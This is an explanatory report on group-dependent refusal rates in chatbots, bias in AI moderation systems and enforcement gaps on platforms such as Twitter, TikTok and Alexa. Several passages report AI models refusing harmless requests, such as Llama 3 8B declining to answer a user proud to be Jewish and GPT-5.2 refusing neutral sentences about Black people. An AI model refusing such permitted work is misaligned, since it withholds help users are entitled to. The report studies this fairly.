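| Yemeni, American | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Fat, skinny | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
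| Senior citizen, teenager | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

These are the most extreme pairs, so they overstate the typical gap. Averaged over the five models, the gap was above 20 points for 18 of the 44 pairs, but it was 3.5 points between Christians and atheists and 0.5 between blind and deaf people.

Most of these models shielded poor people, senior citizens and janitors, whom Meta does not fully protect. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest gap was for wealth.

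Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a ranking of social privilege and refuse jokes that punch down it. Averages over the four models other than Grok show the ranking even in pairs where it isn't obvious:

- An American joking about Chinese people: 71% refused, against 41% in reverse.
- A software engineer joking about janitors: 52%, against 22%.
- A lawyer joking about janitors: 47%, against 20%.
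- A Christian joking about Muslims: 73%, against 60%.

Avoiding jokes that punch down doesn't explain all of the models' refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 12.5 points more cautious when the request named a Christian speaker joking about Hindus than when it named no speaker, but it was also 15 points more cautious when a Hindu joked about Christians. It seems to have responded to religious rivalry itself, whichever group was the target. Models were also much more likely to allow jokes about the speaker's own group, whatever its status. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes about White people 36 points less often when the speaker was White, and GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people 45 points less often when the speaker was fat.

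### Why Grok differs

Most of Grok 4's gaps were small, and eight of the ten could be due to chance. The exceptions were race, at 25 points, and disability, at 10. The other gaps are small partly because Grok 4 rarely refuses anything, which leaves little room for its refusal rates to differ between groups.

Another of Kim's experiments suggests that Grok associates a speaker's race with bad intentions about as much as the other models do. The researchers gave each model a joke that mentioned no identity, told by one person to another, and asked whether the teller's intention was benign or malicious. On a scale where identical treatment scores 0 and the maximum is 2, a faster version of Grok 4 rated White people joking to Black listeners 0.34 more malicious than the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.47, GPT-4o 0.20 and Gemini 0.13. Because Grok mostly didn't refuse in the other experiment,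 these results suggest that the models' refusals differ because of developers' choices about refusal, although the two experiments used different versions of Grok.

The same experiment found that the effect was stronger when a joke mocked a group that neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to. Across all five models, the models called jokes about Chinese people malicious 73% of the time when White people told them to Black listeners, and 44% of the time when Black people told them to White listeners.

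### Requests for outright abuse

Khorramrouz and Levy tested a different kind of request in October 2025. They wrote 800 templates asking for plainly hateful material, such as a blog post arguing that a nationality is unworthy of education and healthcare. They filled in the templates with 41 groups, naming only the target, and sent the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

Besides the nationalities, where Mexicans ranked high and Americans, Canadians and the French low, they found:

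- **Religion:** All the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Atheists and Christians were repeatedly among the three least protected.
- **Gender:** Gemini and Llama complied least when the target was transgender men or women, and most when it was men or women.
- **Sexual orientation:** Every model complied most readily when the target was heterosexual people, but the most protected group differed from model to model.

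Taoists don't fit well in a ranking of privilege, since they have little power in most countries. A simpler explanation is that models protect the groups that appear most often in examples of hate speech, and few English-language examples mention Taoists.

The researchers also measured refusal rates for combinations of groups. The rate for Mexican men fell between the rates for Mexicans and for men. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate a lot. When a protected group was combined with a less protected one, the rate was generally close to the protected group's. This is almost the reverse of Facebook's old subset rule, under which one unprotected trait removed the protection.

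Models also wrote longer refusals on average when the target was men. Changing Gemini's optional safety filter from off to its most lenient setting made no significant difference, so Gemini itself, not the filter, probably produced most of these refusals.

The researchers ran each request once. A keyword search caught the obvious refusals, and the models then classified their own answers. When checked against human labels, this method was very accurate at finding full refusals, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 98%. It was poor at telling partial refusals from compliance, with scores of roughly 52% to 58%. The findings about refusals are therefore more reliable than those about compliance.

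### Adjusting for how toxic the prompts are

The studies above use templates to keep the wording the same for every group. Many existing test sets instead contain different prompts about each group. If the prompts about one group are nastier, a model will refuse more of them even if it doesn't favor that group.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, dealt with this in May 2026, in an audit of 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. For each group C, they calculated what the refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix of toxic and benign as the whole test set:

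adjusted rate = P(refusal | C, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | C, benign) × P(benign).

The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap is a group's observed refusal rate minus its adjusted rate, which is the rate expected if the group's prompts were toxic as often as those in the whole test set. Suppose a model refuses 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they are about. If half of the test set is toxic but 60% of the prompts about group C are, the observed rate for C is 28% (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10), the adjusted rate is 25% (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10), and the gap is 3 points.

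The name is misleading because the gap doesn't measure how much a model favors a group. In the example, the model treats every group identically and still gets a gap of 3. The paper describes a non-zero gap as a product of the test set in one place but labels positive values "over-protection" in another, and only the first description can be right. Comparisons between groups should use the adjusted rates. The correction was small in this audit. The largest gap for Llama 3 8B was 1.16 points on ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 statements about 13 groups.

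The differences were larger for harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's benign prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latinos and 16.3% of those about Jews. Because all of these prompts are benign, differences in the share of toxic prompts about each group can't explain the gaps. In one case, a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B refused to reply with anything that might seem discriminatory.

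Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less than racial and religious groups. Their data clearly support this for only one model, Airavata 7B, which gave harmful answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 2.6% to 5.7% of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave harmful answers to a smaller share of toxic prompts about mental disability (0.05%) than about Jews (0.59%). The measurements of harmful answers are also uncertain, because two AI judges agreed only weakly on how often models gave them (a correlation of 0.36). The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused benign prompts (0.99).

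### Where the studies agree

The joke study and the abuse study both found that models refused requests about gay people more often than straight people, and Muslims more often than Christians. Both also found that atheists got little protection and that Americans were among the least protected nationalities. This agreement is the best evidence that the pattern is real, because the studies used different requests, different templates and mostly different models, so a flaw in one set of templates couldn't explain both results.

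The studies disagree about women. GPT-4o refused jokes by men about women 25 percentage points more often than jokes by women about men, but Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant differences between genders for the same model. This is probably because the requests differed. Khorramrouz and Levy's analysis of refusal length included only templates that a model had refused for every group, and their totals imply that GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders. That leaves little room for a gap between genders. Milder requests, such as jokes, leave more room and are closer to what most people would ask for.

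### Is an equal refusal rate the right target?

GPT-4o could have had an asymmetric refusal rate of zero for Black and White people by refusing 75 of the 80 jokes in each direction, or 40, or none. Kim and colleagues think a fair model would refuse hostile jokes and write harmless ones in both directions. By that standard, GPT-4o should have refused 40 each way, and its main fault was refusing harmless jokes about Black people. Fixing this would mean writing more of those jokes rather than refusing more jokes about White people.

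Auditors therefore need separate refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across models between refusing benign prompts and answering toxic ones (r = −0.03). Airavata 7B refused 41% of the benign prompts in one test set and gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic ones.

Refusals can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful posts without the hate, which can help forum moderators. Mixtral, an open-weight model, refused 3.7% of requests on one set of posts and 32.5% on another that names social groups far more often. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that models often refuse reports from people described in a prompt by a protected trait,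 so information from those people is lost. Instructing a model to be careful led to more refusals and worse results.

Finally, a swap test can show that a model treats groups differently, but not that the difference is unjustified. Someone who accepts Matsuda's argument that the same insult does more damage to some groups will think many of these gaps are correct, and refusal counts can't prove them wrong. Of the four requirements for a principled asymmetry, an audit mainly helps check whether rules are applied consistently. For example, a developer who claimed to protect groups with a history of persecution would have to explain why its model protects atheists so little.

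### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Both template studies tested GPT-4o, which may be a poor guide to current models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while most newer models gave ethical reasons, as Claude Opus 4.6 did 92% of the time. The study suggests that refusing without a reason may be a sign of cruder safety training. Nobody seems to have repeated the joke test on the strongest models of late 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from other tasks.

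The clearest sign that a gap persists comes from GPT-5.2. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, published in August, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked it to complete 4,900 English sentences, such as one saying that a member of some group "tends to". It refused 169, and 104 of those concerned race or ethnicity. The paper reports 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person" as refusal rates, but with 50 sentences per group, any rate would be a multiple of 2%. The figures instead appear to be shares of the 169 refusals, which they match exactly (30, 20 and 15). If so, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the sentences about Black people, 40% of those about Asian people and 30% of those about Jewish people.

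Zhang and colleagues count all of these as false refusals because the sentences are neutral. That overstates the case a little, since completing "a Black person tends to" almost requires a generalization about race. But GPT-5.2 completed many similar sentences about other groups, and it refused none of the 4,900 sentences when the researchers translated them into Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language. GPT-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend on particular English words.

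*Physiognomy Revisited*, from October 2026, found that image models refused requests to make a person in a photo look "gay" more often than requests to make them look "straight". The models also refused requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones, a different order from the one in the joke study.

The gaps are much smaller in other tests of recent models. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. They swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected, using pairs with one country on the American side and one on the Chinese side, and refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The small remaining bias went against Americans. When a request aimed to take power away from someone without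 the user gaining any, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if that person was on the American side, and this held equally for American and Chinese models. This fits the earlier finding that models protect Americans least, but the requests contain no insults, so we can't tell from them whether the 30-point gap between jokes about Chinese people and Americans has closed.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) instead varied who was asking, by giving models biographies of invented users with different backgrounds along with requests on political topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these requests overall and 22.0% when the biography suggested a White user. The topic mattered far more: the model refused 72% of requests about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4% of requests and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%, so their refusal rates had little room to vary between users.

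Several models released in 2025 also handled requests for political criticism unequally depending on the target, as the Oversight Board found for national leaders. The evidence therefore supports the claim that unequal refusals persist in some models released since late 2025, but it doesn't show whether the very large gaps in the joke study persist too. Kim's team has published its dataset and code, so anyone with access to current models could check for them by running the same 80 templates several times each.

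## Do moderation systems apply the same rule equally to every group?

Platforms also use AI models and smaller classifiers to judge what people have already written. If these systems are biased, they can delete a person's own words or leave up an attack on them, whereas a biased chatbot might withhold a joke. Researchers can run swap tests on moderation systems too, comparing scores or decisions instead of refusals.

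### Identical sentences, different scores

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested moderation systems on about 1.3 million sentences. Of these, 958,500 were hateful, or 7,668 about each of 125 groups, and the rest were positive or neutral. Each hateful sentence combined the word "all" or "some", the name of a group, a hateful phrase, and usually a call to action, which ranged from vague hostility to specific instructions for harming or excluding people. The groups covered race, religion and gender, but also class, education, interests and political labels, and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names.

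Seven systems scored the sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. Two were moderation services that OpenAI and Mistral offer to other companies, and one was Perspective, an older Google tool for scoring comments. The other four were the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's service.

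The table gives the average scores for two of the groups, on the six systems for which the paper reports both.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

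Each row shows a swap test of one system. OpenAI's service gave much lower scores when the same abuse was about woke people, while Mistral's scores hardly differed between the groups. Scores are harder to compare across systems because the thresholds differ. OpenAI's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63.

Scores varied least for sexual orientation, gender and race (standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.23) and most for education, interests and class (0.30 to 0.31). These figures reflect both disagreement between systems and differences between phrases. But the systems clearly disagreed. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

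The groups with the least predictable protection are mostly ones that Meta's policy leaves out. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. A system designed to protect only a list of characteristics like Meta's should score insults about college dropouts much lower than one designed to catch abuse of anyone. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) addresses this problem by breaking the definition into an explicit checklist.

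Some evidence suggests that individual models also applied their own standards unevenly. The general-purpose models gave a yes-or-no verdict as well as a score, and the researchers estimated the score at which each model's verdict switched to "hateful". Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians and woke people but at about 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence about Asians needed a higher score to count as hate speech. For the worst slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had switching points near zero, but this may only be because they flagged almost everything containing those slurs, which would leave no real switching point to find.

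Some disagreements between moderation systems reflect policy choices that a platform might not know it is making. Claude scored positive sentences containing racial slurs for Black people, such as a claim that they are all "great people", from 0.855 to 0.998. OpenAI's service scored them from 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Mistral's result would suit a platform that bans praise for hate groups, and OpenAI's would suit one that bans only attacks on people.

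These were English sentences made from templates, and companies have since released newer models. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), a later paper on ideological bias in hate speech detection, attributes the differences between models to censorship as companies deploy it, not to safety training alone. Neither result directly shows what happens on a particular platform. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Facebook, Instagram and X don't say which models they use, though Fasching thinks they are very likely using or considering similar ones.

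### Too much removed and too much missed

Disagreement between systems doesn't show which is wrong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) compared five commercial services with human labels, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. It measured over-moderation as the share of harmless texts a service flagged, and under-moderation as the share of hateful texts it missed.

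The table shows both error rates on two of the four datasets. One contains short posts in which the abuse is mostly open, and the other contains real posts that often only imply a stereotype.

| Service | Open abuse: harmless texts flagged | Open abuse: hateful texts missed | Implied: harmless texts flagged | Implied: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
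| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

When the hate was only implied, every service missed more hateful texts and flagged fewer harmless ones. This suggests that they react more to particular words than to a post's meaning.

The labels also contain errors. When the researchers reread a sample of the texts labeled harmless that services had flagged, they judged 2% to 13% of them hateful, depending on the service. They also judged 7% to 12% of the texts labeled hateful that services had missed to be harmless.

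The services tended to over-moderate texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts in a partly synthetic dataset of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jews, including at least 185 harmless ones. Most services often missed hate speech about disabled people, and Microsoft's also tended to miss it about Asian and Latino people. The services made both kinds of error with LGBTQ people, flagging harmless posts about them and missing implied attacks on them.

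To find out why the services misclassified some texts, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in those texts and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" helped get harmless texts flagged, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful texts avoid being flagged. They also tested swapping words within 34 pairs. Scores were an average of 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its counterpart for the majority group, but only 0.05 higher with the broader label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latino people mostly got lower scores than words for white people, so the services didn't penalize every minority.

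The developers disclose little about their training data, but a public dataset shows how a classifier could learn to treat neutral words for marginalized groups as signs of hate speech. In that dataset, which includes open abuse, human labelers had marked 85% of the sentences containing such words as hate speech. A classifier trained on these sentences can label most of them correctly by flagging every sentence that contains one of the words.

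An earlier audit found that moderation systems can wrongly flag harmless texts about majority groups too. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five systems on more than 560,000 texts, including plot summaries of films and television shows that ratings boards had approved for teenagers. For each of nine groups, they divided a system's rate of wrongly flagging texts about the group by its rate for all texts. A result of 2 means the system wrongly flagged texts about the group twice as often as average.

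For online comments and similar short texts, the group wrongly flagged most often was LGBTQ people for Perspective (1.58 times the average), non-Christians for OpenAI's service (2.19), and white people for both Claude (1.97) and Llama Guard (2.33), a filter model built on Meta's Llama. For longer texts, mostly plot summaries, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged those about men 5.05 times as often as average. Perhaps films about men contain more violence, which the systems often flagged even in stories suitable for teenagers. These ratios don't show how common the errors were, since 5% against 1% gives the same ratio as 50% against 10%. Picking the worst of nine groups also exaggerates the typical gap.

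The reasons for flagging also varied by group. Systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about sexual orientation (straight or gay) as sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. Proebsting and colleagues count only wrongly flagged speech, so their audit can't show whether the systems also missed attacks on those groups.

### How a group can lose in both directions

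People who say a platform silences a minority and people who say it fails to protect the same minority can both be right. Suppose a platform enforces a ban on hateful posts by removing every post that contains a word on a warning list. Members of group A often use those words about themselves, and people who hate group A have learned to attack it in code. Members of group B rarely use the words, and people who attack group B mostly do so openly. The counts in the table are invented.

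| Posts | Total | Removed | Left up | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, by members of A | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 200 removed (20%) |
| Harmless, by members of B | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 20 removed (2%) |
| Hateful, against A | 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 left up (60%) |
| Hateful, against B | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 left up (20%) |

Members of group A have ten times as many harmless posts removed as members of group B, and three times as many attacks on group A stay up as attacks on group B. The platform applies the same word list to everyone, but its policy bans hateful posts, not words, so these differences are an enforcement asymmetry.

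Total removals alone could wrongly suggest that the platform was more vigilant on A's behalf. It removed 280 posts by or against A and 180 by or against B, but only 80 of the 280 (29%) were hateful, compared with 160 of the 180 (89%) for B.

Making the system stricter or more lenient doesn't solve the problem. A longer list would catch more attacks on A but also delete more of A's harmless posts, and a shorter one would do the opposite. Platforms that use real services face the same trade-off when they choose the score above which they act. On the partly synthetic dataset, Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless texts but missed 75% of hateful ones. It would score a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower cutoff would have caught many more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

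A cutoff that works well on average can still fail one group, and a platform that checks only overall accuracy would miss this. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors, using the cutoff that gave each detector its best overall result. Nearly all the detectors did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of them as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when the researchers went back to the original study's results, so they blame their choice of cutoffs.

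Most of these tests vary what a text is about. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) varied the speaker instead. They took 3,000 sentences and either stated the speaker's ethnicity or had a model rewrite the sentence in one of five dialects. GPT-4 Turbo, the most stable of the four models tested, classified about 2% of sentences differently when they stated the ethnicity and 8% to 11% when they changed the dialect. Harmless sentences were more likely to be reclassified as hateful in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the others.

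Some of these changes reflect poor rewriting. In one example, a threat to shoot children became a suggestion in British slang that a "bashing" would sort them out. The verdict changed from hateful to not hateful, possibly because the threat was milder. The result for harmless sentences is more worrying, but researchers still need to confirm it with text written by speakers of these dialects.

### Arabic posts that Facebook removed

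Audits of commercial moderation services miss much of what a platform does, because platforms also rely on human moderators and users' reports. Outsiders seldom see the posts platforms remove, so Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. They began on May 23, 2021, three days after a cease-fire between Israel and Hamas, and collected 448 usable posts, 82% of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

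Ten Arab annotators then judged each post by Facebook's own community standards, and about 60% of the time they decided that it broke no rule. When asked for their personal opinion, they said 71% of the time that Facebook didn't need to act, so some of them must have thought that a post broke the rules but should stay up anyway. About two thirds of the users, roughly 300 people, had appealed, and 16 of them got a restriction lifted.

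This study doesn't show that Facebook treated Arabic posts worse than others, because its sample has no posts in Hebrew or English and none that Facebook left up. One author, who had about 10,000 followers, mostly Arabs, recruited participants through Facebook while activists were campaigning against the company. Of those who submitted posts, 93% called Facebook "highly biased". Two of the three researchers say they sympathize with the Palestinians. The researchers did check that the posts were plausible by publishing ten of them from a new account, which Facebook banned the next day.

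The study is better evidence that Facebook and the annotators understood the same text differently. The annotators may have been too lenient toward posts on their own side, or Facebook may have misread Arabic. Asking Hebrew speakers to judge the same posts, and Arabic speakers to judge deleted Hebrew ones, would help separate these explanations. The mix of people on a company's moderation teams could matter for the same reason.

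Even when enforced consistently, a rule about a single word can also affect one language community far more than others. Magdy and colleagues report that Facebook had banned posts containing the Arabic word *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr". Such a ban would mostly remove posts by people who write in Arabic. In July 2024 the company said it had lifted the ban, except for posts that broke its other rules.

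### Why Twitter suspended more Trump supporters

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more often than liberals, and Twitter did suspend them more often after the 2020 election. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them Donald Trump supporters and half Joe Biden supporters. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

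They also found that, in the month before the election, the typical user in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to unreliable news sites as the typical user in the Biden group. A rule against sharing such links would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters than Biden supporters, even if nobody at Twitter had considered how users voted. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that even a politically neutral policy on low-quality information would punish conservatives more and could look biased.

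A neutral rule needn't suspend users in proportion to the number of bad links they share, so the similarity between the two ratios, 4 and 4.4, doesn't prove that Twitter was either neutral or biased. Suppose that one user shares 12 bad links and another shares 3, and that the platform has a 10% chance of catching each link. If it suspends people the first time it catches them, the first user has a 72% chance of being suspended (1 − 0.9¹²) and the second has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), a ratio of 2.6. If it waits until the third time, the chances are 11% and 0.1%, a ratio of over 100, even though both rules treat the two users identically.

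Trump supporters shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when researchers counted only Republicans' ratings of the sites, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* (2024). The researchers had anticipated critics' objection that "misinformation" is a slippery term and that left-leaning fact-checkers may have labeled conservative sites as unreliable. They therefore asked both eight fact-checkers and a politically balanced sample of 970 ordinary Americans to rate the sites.

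A follow-up study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), also avoids relying on fact-checkers. It uses notes that X users propose to correct misleading posts, which X shows only when people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. The study found that this process flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and that the gap wasn't due to X having more Republican users. Both studies make it hard to blame the partisan difference in sharing misinformation on biased raters.

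The study's results don't show why Twitter suspended particular accounts, as Reason points out. Some of the suspensions may have had nothing to do with news links. After the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. The removals fell within the nine months of the study and could account for part of the gap in suspension rates between Trump and Biden supporters. The researchers say their analysis doesn't rule out bias. A more direct test would compare suspension rates for Trump and Biden supporters who had broken the same rules equally often, and it would need Twitter's records of why it suspended each account.

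Balanced ratings can't show that a platform chose fairly which kinds of bad behavior to police, and the platform may know in advance which side a rule will affect most. Even if everyone agrees that certain sites are unreliable, someone could ask why people should lose their accounts for sharing them but not for other bad behavior. To answer, Twitter would need a reason that it applied to comparable behavior on both sides.

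In Jackson (2025), *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, the engineering professor David Broniatowski reports that Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies led it to remove vaccine-skeptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. One would expect some gap from a rule against false claims about vaccines. But Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content, which Broniatowski takes as a sign of flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

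The gap could also change or reverse. Rand says the argument would be the same if liberals shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. Fil Menczer, a computer scientist, found no evidence of platform bias in his studies of Twitter in 2017 and 2019. He told Jackson that such old results can't rule out political censorship today, and mentioned reports that X has suspended several liberal journalists since Elon Musk bought it.

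## How do users notice unequal rules, and how do they exploit them?

Users can't see the records that might show whether Twitter suspended Trump and Biden supporters for the same behavior. People who suspect a platform or an AI model of a double standard instead use leaked documents, compare their own treatment with someone else's, or run small tests and post the results. These methods have uncovered real inequalities, but they have also produced persuasive evidence of some that didn't exist.

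### Leaks and comparisons

A leak can be the best evidence because it may reveal the rule itself, not just its results. Before a leaked training slide revealed Facebook's subset rule in 2017, users whose posts about white men were removed could only guess at it. But leaks are rare, and there may be no document that describes a model's pattern of refusals.

When the rules haven't leaked, people compare how they and others are treated. For *I'm not sure what difference is between their content and mine*, Ma and Kou (2022) interviewed 21 people who earned money from YouTube videos and had between about 2,000 and 497,000 subscribers. The interviewees judged YouTube's fairness partly by whether it treated them like their peers, whether its decisions were consistent with each other and with its policies, and whether they had any say in how visible their videos were. Ma and Kou recruited only people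 whom YouTube had moderated, and found some of them by searching Twitter for complaints, so the interviews show how creators with a grievance reason but not how common grievances are.

Sometimes comparing two similar videos gives users quite good evidence of unequal treatment. In August 2022, YouTube age-restricted a video by Cory DeVante Williams, a Black gamer whose channel, CoryxKenshin, had more than 14 million subscribers. The restriction meant fewer viewers and less advertising money, and Williams's appeal failed. According to Tubefilter's *Did CoryxKenshin catch YouTube's content moderation team playing favorites?* (2022), Williams then noticed that Markiplier, another top gamer, who isn't Black, had played the same part of the same horror game without a restriction. YouTube lifted the restriction after Williams complained. When he asked why approval had depended on someone else's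 video, YouTube restricted both.

YouTube clearly applied its age rule unevenly, since similar footage got different results. The case is much weaker evidence that race was the reason, because two channels differ in many ways and Williams didn't know who had rejected the appeal. Williams also hesitated to accuse YouTube of discrimination.

Comparisons are less reliable when the suspected penalty is invisible. Many users believe that platforms "shadow ban" people, or show their posts to fewer viewers without telling them. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a U.S. survey in which users most often concluded they had been shadow banned from a drop in engagement (44%) or a check from a second account (42%).

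Ibrahim and Girmay tested the idea in April 2026 by recording the view counts of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposite sides of three topics: U.S. immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they pooled all 556,946 readings, as many earlier comparisons had pooled posts, they found a gap in views per follower between the sides that appeared to have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of arising by chance. The gap disappeared when they instead calculated one value for each account.

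The pooled analysis went wrong because hourly readings of the same video are nearly copies of each other. If N readings come from accounts with m readings each, and readings from the same account have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent readings. Here m averages about 8,300. With a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 556,946 readings would be worth about 134. What remained of the gap came from differences other than political stance. The side that looked suppressed had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic.

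The researchers did find a large difference in engagement. If you pick one account from each side at random, the anti-Trump account will get more reactions per view about 75% of the time, and the pro-Palestinian account about 82% of the time. These accounts had unusually active audiences, which doesn't fit well with the idea that TikTok was hiding them. The audit can't rule out a small effect or the demotion of individual posts, and the researchers chose the accounts by hand. Individual creators can easily make the same mistake, because someone who compares 50 of their own videos with 50 of a rival's is comparing only two accounts.

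### Why one pair of screenshots proves little

Anyone can run a swap test on a chatbot in a minute and post the two answers side by side. At least on YouTube, though, people make accusations more often than they run tests. Reynolds and Hallinan (2023), in *YouTube Doesn't Care About Creators*, coded 250 videos about YouTube's accountability. Of these, 72 alleged bias against demographic groups of creators, and 14 were experiments meant to test the algorithm. The researchers started their search from three videos about one such experiment, so their sample may overstate how common tests are.

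Users also choose which screenshots to post, so a pair that seems to show a double standard may be the result of chance. If a model ignored gender and refused 10% of all jokes at random, and 1,000 people each asked it for one joke about men and one about women, about 90 of them (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) would get only the joke about men. About 90 others would get only the joke about women. These 180 people would seem to have proof of a double standard, while the other 820 would get the same result for both requests and have little reason to post it.

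Repeating the test removes most of these false alarms. The chance of getting the same mismatch in both of two more attempts is 0.09², or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one of the first 90 people would get it both times.

### Alexa on Harris and Trump

On September 3, 2024, nine weeks before the U.S. presidential election, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa said it couldn't provide content promoting a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa called her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave several reasons to vote for her. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) reported that the video got millions of views and that other users seemed to receive the same uneven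 answers.

Amazon called the answers errors "that never should have happened" and said that Alexa has no political opinions. Trump spokesman Steven Cheung accused the company of election interference and said it wouldn't have caught the error if nobody had posted about it.

Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites a more detailed explanation from a person familiar with Amazon's briefing to staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Amazon had written fixed replies, called manual overrides, for questions about why to vote for Trump or Joe Biden. It hadn't written one for Harris, who entered the race when Biden withdrew on July 21, because few users were asking. Between that day and September 2, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Internal documents that The Washington Post obtained point to Info LLM, a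 language model that Amazon had added to Alexa in late 2023 to make it more accurate. Both accounts can be true if Info LLM wrote the answers about Harris and an override kept it from answering about Trump.

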